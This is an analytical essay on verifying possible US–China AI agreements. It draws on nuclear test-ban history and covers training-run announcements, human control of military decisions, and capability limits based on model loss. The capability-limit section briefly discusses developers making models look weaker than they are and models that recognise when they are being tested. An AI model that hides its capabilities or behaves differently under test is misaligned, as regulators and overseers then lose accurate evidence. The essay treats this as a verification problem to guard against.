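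Whether it does depends on which improves faster, detection or spying. In the invented example above, meters at the fence of a site with many secrets catch 30 per cent of breaches and could give the watcher a gain of 5 units. If better software raises the detection rate to 50 per cent and the possible gain to 8 units, the meters can support a deal. If the possible gain rises to 12 instead, they become too dangerous to allow.

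Nobody has measured this balance for data centres, so the loop is plausible but unproven. Negotiators can also escape it. In the missile talks, they spent years arguing over unlimited access, then agreed on a narrower check that both sides considered sufficient.

### Separating the answer from the secret

The natural reply to Daley is that engineers can build a check that reveals only whether a state is complying, a property Daley calls filterability. The missile sensor came close to this. Data-centre designs that release only short fingerprints of network traffic have the same aim, but the recorder that Cankaya and colleagues describe is still a proposal.

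*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes another design, in which an AI auditor runs in a protected part of a chip, reads the private data, and answers only true-or-false questions about it. A cap on the number of questions limits leakage to about 80 bits a session, the most that 80 yes-or-no answers can carry. Even a thousand sessions would release about 10 kilobytes, far too little to copy a large model. But the checking side never sees the evidence, so it has to trust both the chip and the auditor's judgement. Having to trust the chip could by itself make the design unacceptable to rivals.

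Very narrow checks also leave more doubt. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much undeclared work could escape a checker who sees only a data centre's power use and the declared numerical precision of its calculations. With further reasonable checks and assumptions, the checker could reduce the paper's worst-case measure by about 70 per cent, from 1.16 to 0.34. The lower figure assumes that energy use per operation varies little between chips. Measurements on several Nvidia A100s agreed to within 2 or 3 per cent, but the paper predicts larger differences between chip generations, which it did not measure.

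Daley cites other recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, none involving a hostile state. The reply therefore holds for some well-defined questions under test conditions. It is weaker against a rival who combines the answers with satellite images, job advertisements and stolen documents, because no check can be designed to prevent that.

A neutral inspectorate could instead see everything and report only whether a state complied. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would work if both sides trusted the inspectors. Iraq is a discouraging precedent, because the CIA penetrated United Nations inspection teams there.

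### Three inspections or seven

Even with a perfectly filtered check, rivals must still agree on how much checking is enough. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union argued about this for years while trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an earthquake from a nuclear test, so the United States wanted to inspect some of the doubtful sites.

Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that the Americans first asked for 20 inspections a year, a fifth of the unidentified events they expected on Soviet territory. The Soviets offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and then returned to two or three. Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections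 in an informal conversation without an interpreter, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. In February 1963 the Americans lowered their request to seven, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*, and the Soviets still refused.

Suppose there were 100 unidentified events a year and five were secret tests. If inspectors picked sites at random and always recognised a test, three visits would have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one, and seven visits a 31 per cent chance. Better seismology could have improved both figures, but each government would still have had to decide what risk to accept.

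American officials disagreed about how much verification a nuclear test ban needed. Secretary of State Christian Herter would have settled for an imperfect system that discouraged cheating, while conservative Republican senators demanded an ironclad one. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought that the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one. The military chiefs had doubts about verification, but they also wanted to keep testing, so more inspections would not have won them over.

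The political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied disputes over verification in a 1990 dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, and later in a book. According to Daley's summary of her history, instruments can show what a monitoring system would miss, but politicians decide whether that is tolerable. Later American decisions support this. The Senate approved the ban on biological weapons although negotiators had always considered it hard to verify, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Seismometers had not become any worse when the Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with a stricter one, "effective" verification, a change reported in the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*.

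Coe and Vaynman give politics a smaller role. In their view, critics at home have influence mainly because states cannot safely allow the access that would satisfy those critics. The test-ban talks also offer some support for this view. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position", so he had his own reasons to refuse seven inspections, regardless of what the American senators wanted.

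The AI equivalent of arguing over three or seven would be arguing over how large an undeclared run a system must catch, how likely it must be to catch it, and how quickly. Opponents could invent ever more elaborate ways to cheat and call each one a fatal flaw. Daley suggests agreeing beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test for, then having independent teams repeat the tests and publish error ranges. This would make it harder to keep changing the requirements, though it would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

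### Who gains from a freeze

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is restrained too. Even with that confidence, one side may prefer to race, and inspections cannot make it want restraint.

A country that believes a lead in AI will become permanent has little reason to slow down, or even to announce its training runs, since a warning gives its rival time to respond. Daley thinks announcements have the best chance when neither side can be sure a temporary lead will last. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on the grounds that the United States would lose its advantage over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead.

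The country that is behind worries that a freeze would preserve its rival's lead. If American companies are six months ahead, a well-verified freeze keeps them six months ahead for as long as it lasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on AI companies to slow down and urged Washington to tighten its controls on chip exports to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, presents both Amodei's appeal and politicians' rejection of a moratorium as ways of holding China back. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the paper that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

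Global Times quoted only experts who shared this view, and they offered no evidence about Amodei's motives. But Amodei could have made the same proposal out of sincere fear of AI or to protect an American lead, so Beijing can learn little about his motive from the proposal itself. A common ceiling that let China catch up before both sides stopped would answer the Chinese objection, but it would give Washington a reason to refuse.

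If both states accepted the same number of inspections, one would still concede more than the other. Coe and Vaynman note that during the Cold War the more open United States favoured inspections because outsiders could already learn so much about it. Chinese inspectors in Virginia might likewise learn less about American power supplies and construction than American inspectors in Inner Mongolia would learn about China's. Inspections that exposed training methods could instead favour China, because the leading companies are American and have more worth stealing.

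### What states accept instead

States often settle for agreements they can check without letting inspectors in. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections, and the negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors. They agreed on a text within ten days. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but Burr and Montford point out that it also made underground testing routine and so helped the superpowers keep developing their weapons.

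Talks, incident warnings and outside observation are easier to accept because they don't require a state to let inspectors in. An incident line exposes only what the sender chooses to report, and satellites can photograph a data centre without its owner's consent. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could also regulate how AI is used rather than what is built. For instance, two governments might promise not to let AI agents attack each other's hospitals. The victim would see a breach without inspecting the other side's computers, but only after the attack.

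The 1963 compromise would be harder to repeat for training runs. Negotiators could separate nuclear tests that outsiders could detect from those that required inspectors. Satellite images don't allow the same separation of training runs, because they show a data centre's capacity but not what it is used for.

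## Three promises tested against every option

An option that works well for one promise about AI can be useless for another. Three promises show how wide the difference is:

- to announce every training run above 10²⁷ operations before it starts
- to keep humans involved in major military decisions
- to keep AI models below an agreed capability limit

Neither the United States nor China has promised to announce its training runs. The military promise is based on Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a capability limit for AI companies rather than states.

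### Announcing every run above 10²⁷ operations

The most obvious breach is not announcing a run. A developer could also report a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations as 1.2 × 10²⁷, or announce it two months late. Or it could train a model with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, stop, and later train the same model with another 6 × 10²⁶. Each half is below the threshold, but the finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁷. The threshold therefore has to apply to all the compute that goes into one set of weights. Daley adds that a run could be spread over several companies or countries, and thinks a real arrangement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

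A run of this size needs the equivalent of about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, which makes it much easier to catch than a small one. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China equal about 1.8 million H100s, so the run would occupy about 16 per cent of them. If inspectors picked chips at random and always recognised undeclared training, 18 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding it. If they recognised it only half the time, 36 checks would have a 95 per cent chance. At one check a day, they would probably find the run within two to five weeks, while there was still time to object.

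That calculation assumes that the developer uses declared chips and that inspectors can get to them. Without inspectors, satellites could show that a country had enough capacity, often long before a run began, but not that the run was under way. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies also rent foreign compute equal to about a million H100s, enough for three such runs at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that moving chips is easier to hide than moving uranium, because border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation and chips give off none.

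Published papers, released weights and joint tests would reveal an unannounced run only after it had produced a model. An insider might reveal it sooner. Daley says a system that finds a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

Even if both sides announced every training run, they would gradually learn less from the announcements. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today will need only a ninth as many in two years. Daley points out that developers can also add capabilities without another training run, by giving a model more computing time to reason when people use it.

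### Keeping humans involved in major military decisions

A system that chose a major target and attacked it on its own would be an obvious breach. But suppose an officer approves 600 targets in ten hours, or one per minute. The records would show 600 human decisions, but not whether the officer considered any of the targets or simply accepted the software's list. The two governments could disagree in good faith about whether that counts as human involvement.

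*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and that AI has no equivalent. A headquarters where people make the decisions may have the same computers as one where software does, and the difference may be a standing order or a single setting. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside a model, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Even a complete understanding of the model would not show whether an officer had to confirm its advice.

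Satellites therefore cannot help, and armies do not publish their targeting software. A signed report from a server could in principle confirm that it was running a program that waits for human approval. But the armed forces would have to let a rival install or inspect the equipment, and they would choose which servers the report covered. Harack and colleagues rated agreements on AI-enabled weapons the hardest to verify of those they assessed, and saw only limited prospects even after five years of serious work.

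The best hope of detecting a breach is a spy, an intercepted order or an officer who talks, and nobody can predict when one will turn up. An attack might also provide a clue. If a country launched a counterattack two seconds after radar detected a missile, nobody chose the target in those two seconds. But a commander might have authorised that response a year earlier, and the wording of the promise leaves it unclear whether this would count. After an accident, the government at fault could use an incident channel to admit what happened, if it wanted to.

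Both sides could at least write down what they mean by human control. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting contained no military pledge, but its arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for keeping weapon systems under human control and for ways to control quality and respond to risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A more useful text would specify who must approve an attack, how much time they must have to decide, and what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operators. A rival could not directly check whether the other side was following the text, but it could compare the text with anything a defector or an accident later revealed.

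For now, confidence in this promise depends mostly on each side's motives for keeping it. Few leaders want software to start a war. That motive is weaker in a battle where the enemy jams radio links, because a weapon that has to wait for a human may be unable to act.

### Keeping models below a capability limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the company's figures on how well its models predict text. It suggests that AI companies use this measure to compare their models and set common safety standards. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

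To calculate the measure, testers give a model text that it has not seen before and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −log₂(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = 2^loss

If the model gave four consecutive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, their losses are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits. The average is 1.75 bits, and the perplexity is about 3.4. This is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity means a better model.

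Loss has advantages as the basis for a limit. Developers can track it during training, so a monitor with access to the run could see it approach the limit before the model was finished. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on compute misses. An employee of the testing organisation METR made this second point in a personal comment quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

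Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with the company's own loss figures and three objections. The first is that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning and so misses everything this stage adds (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In this later stage of training, a model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as its developer wants. The figures for four OpenAI models show how much this stage can add.

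| Model | Loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. thezvi notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Two governments that relied on loss alone would have seen hardly any progress in that time.

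Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the number by how they set up training or format the test. Comparisons between companies are difficult even when nobody cheats. Suppose one model treats "inspector" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 4 bits. Another splits the word in two and gives each part a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits per token. Both models have a total loss of 4 bits on the word, but their perplexities are 16 and 4. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. They would still have to agree on the text, and a Chinese model may do better on Chinese text than an American one of equal ability.

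A company that wanted to exceed a limit would also need its model to look weaker than it is. Almost anyone can make a model predict badly, whereas the high scores companies normally want take hard work. The checking side would therefore have to choose the text and run the test itself, on the actual weights. A rival would have to do this in a sealed room like those proposed for checking training runs, because few companies would hand over the weights of their best model.

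Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would close the largest gap but bring back the problems of ordinary testing, including models that recognise a test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

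Other proposals measure the work instead of the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about the same access as its own risk teams. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. They expect companies to relabel such work, so they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that matters. Checkers could build on the methods for auditing training runs, but they would have to judge what each computation was for, which is harder than measuring its size.

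A breach of the capability limit would most likely be an unreleased model, which neither joint tests nor open weights would reveal. Even when developers release a model, they do not always publish the version from before reinforcement learning, which outsiders would need to measure loss. Satellite images cannot show whether a model is strong or weak. Equipment inside a declared data centre might detect the breach during training, if both sides trusted the measure.

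Companies can publish their own figures in the meantime, and OpenAI's figures included a model it had not released. The United Nations warned in 2025 guidance that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Some Chinese experts also want more than self-reporting. Dong argues for replicable safety tests by third parties and for records that a developer cannot secretly alter. Dong also notes that cryptography can prove some facts about a model without revealing its weights.

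*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is right if each company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, but too harsh if companies agree on numbers and let someone else judge the safeguards.

### What each option would establish

The entries for data centres and treaties assume that the monitoring equipment works as intended, which no one had shown at full scale by December 2026.

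| Option | Announce runs above 10²⁷ | Humans in major military decisions | Models below a capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific exchange and joint testing | That a tested model is strong enough to suggest a large run | What each side's experts mean by human involvement | How the submitted model performed in that test |
| Open publication | The size of a released model and a rough compute estimate, after training | The official policy | The abilities of released models, after release |
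| Talks and warning channels | Which runs count, and any breach a government admits | Agreed wording, and any accident a government reports | The agreed limit, and any breach a government admits |
| Outside observation | Whether a country has the capacity, but rarely whether it has started a run | Almost nothing, unless an insider talks | Almost nothing, unless an insider talks |
| Checks inside data centres | The size of declared runs, and within weeks most large undeclared runs on declared chips | Which software runs on the servers the military opens | The score of a declared model, possibly during training |
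| Formal treaty | The same, with a lasting right of entry and perhaps a right to search undeclared sites | A legal duty, with little more evidence | The same, with a right to test unreleased models |

Stronger access helps most with training runs, because inspectors can count chips and hours. It also helps with a capability limit, once the two sides have a measure that a developer cannot manipulate. It does little to verify the military promise, since even an inspector inside a command centre would have to take the hosts' word for what would happen in a war.

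### Where to start

The United States and China could expand scientific exchanges immediately, but the checks that would yield the best evidence still need years of engineering. People who want those checks disagree about whether scientific exchanges are the way to get them.

Shih and colleagues, twelve Chinese and Western authors whose paper the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, argue for working on verification together. They begin with the lessons of past cooperation and ask how far the two countries could cooperate on checking AI. They think verification could let the two countries work together on more shared risks, because each would have more reason to believe that the other was keeping its word.

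The next step is to turn a goal, such as "keep dangerous models under control", into a claim that someone can check, such as "no model in this data centre scores above the agreed limit on this test". The paper then compares three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treats them as complementary. For a promise about training runs, oversight could mean auditors who examine a developer's records, proof could mean cryptographic evidence that the records are genuine, and infrastructure could mean meters and recorders in the data centre. The auditors might notice a suspicious gap in the records that the meter readings could not explain, and the meters might detect computing missing from the records.

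Shih and colleagues propose joint research on tools that both countries trust, followed by testing and discussions with officials and industry. They want this work to prepare for more capable AI, which may require more ambitious measures than either government would accept now. Their group includes Chinese members, which is a small sign of progress since Bucknall and colleagues wrote on the subject in 2025.

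The Institute for Progress wants the two governments to do more of this work themselves. It recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draw up joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures, so that they have the option of a deal without deciding now whether to make one. The guidelines would follow an "if-then" rule. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research were too risky beyond a certain threshold, and companies that reached it would have incentives to move people and chips to safety work or applications.

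This plan would produce usable tools sooner than academic research alone, but China might not trust tools from the institute's proposed American consortium. Even good tools would leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges its survey does not cover.

Another proposal starts with export controls. The United States already has to find out where its chips end up, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checking this now would test methods that could later support an international agreement. The idea is practical because the tools would be useful even if no agreement followed. But one country would be checking the other, and Beijing may come to associate the tools with American efforts to hold it back.

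Peter Salib doubts that China will join a deal to slow AI just because the tools exist. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), which he wrote with Simon Goldstein, argues that Beijing will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade with China until it agrees to mutual limits.

Trade pressure could also help after a deal. Daley lists suspending market access as a possible penalty for a breach. Suppose again that a state expects to gain 5 units by cheating. If it would lose 10 units when caught, the other side has to catch it half the time to deter it. If it would also lose trade worth 15 units, for a total of 25, catching it one time in five is enough. A heavy penalty can therefore make up for weak monitoring, but it also makes every false alarm more damaging, because an honest state would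 lose the same 25 units.

The threat has two weaknesses. Washington would still need verification, because it would have to know whether China was complying before deciding when to relax or restore the pressure. The AI talks also take place under the two countries' trade consultations, and a trade fight could end both. Salib is probably right that China will not accept a permanent second place, but that does not mean pressure would make it accept a deal.

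Evidence of danger might do more. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer recalls that China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", but thinks this may change if Chinese companies start to see catastrophic risks in their own models. If so, sharing methods for testing dangerous capabilities could bring an agreement closer without any talk of verification. Anton Leicht would have AI companies agree on a standard and how to judge compliance before governments make it international. Washington faces the same difficulty. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse report that Vice President JD Vance, asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, said he did not know, because China might not pause either.

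### Whether exchange leads to checks or replaces them

Supporters of exchange can point to the seismologists, whose private stations in Kazakhstan came before the official joint measurements and the Senate's approval of the test-limit treaty. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues for starting with joint research on governance. In March 2026, for example, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate advanced AI. Experts who know each other's rules and vocabulary can design a joint test much faster than strangers.

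Critics fear that meetings will become a substitute for verification. A leader under pressure to do something about AI can point to a dialogue, and officials may relax more than the evidence justifies and stop paying for satellites or engineers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a related danger, that the official AI dialogue becomes a channel rather than a lasting process.

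The history supports a narrower version of each claim. The Soviet doctors' tour did give some American scientists false comfort, but little evidence suggests that exchanging information under the Biological Weapons Convention kept its members from agreeing on inspections. The seismic exchanges helped partly because the scientists brought instruments, but also because Soviet leaders wanted a deal at the time.

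For AI, delay is a bigger problem than false comfort. The Group of Scientific Experts needed eight years to reach its first large test. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, dates the center's work with the Brookings Institution to October 2019. Seven years later, neither government can verify any of the three promises. Exchanges that produce only statements and papers could continue for another seven years without making verification possible.

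Whether exchange is worth starting with depends on the promise. For training runs, it can lead directly to a joint measurement, which the two countries could schedule now. For military decisions, the talks would not lead to any check, so the danger of false comfort is greatest there. An agreed definition prevents misunderstandings, but officials should not change their estimate of the other side's conduct because of it.

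A capability limit needs exchange first, because the two sides have no common measure of capability to check. Kaplan notes that companies measure loss with their own code, so only the trends in their figures are comparable. American and Chinese engineers could begin by running their own code on the same open-weight model and the same text. This would show them how far their methods differ without requiring either side to reveal anything about its unreleased models.
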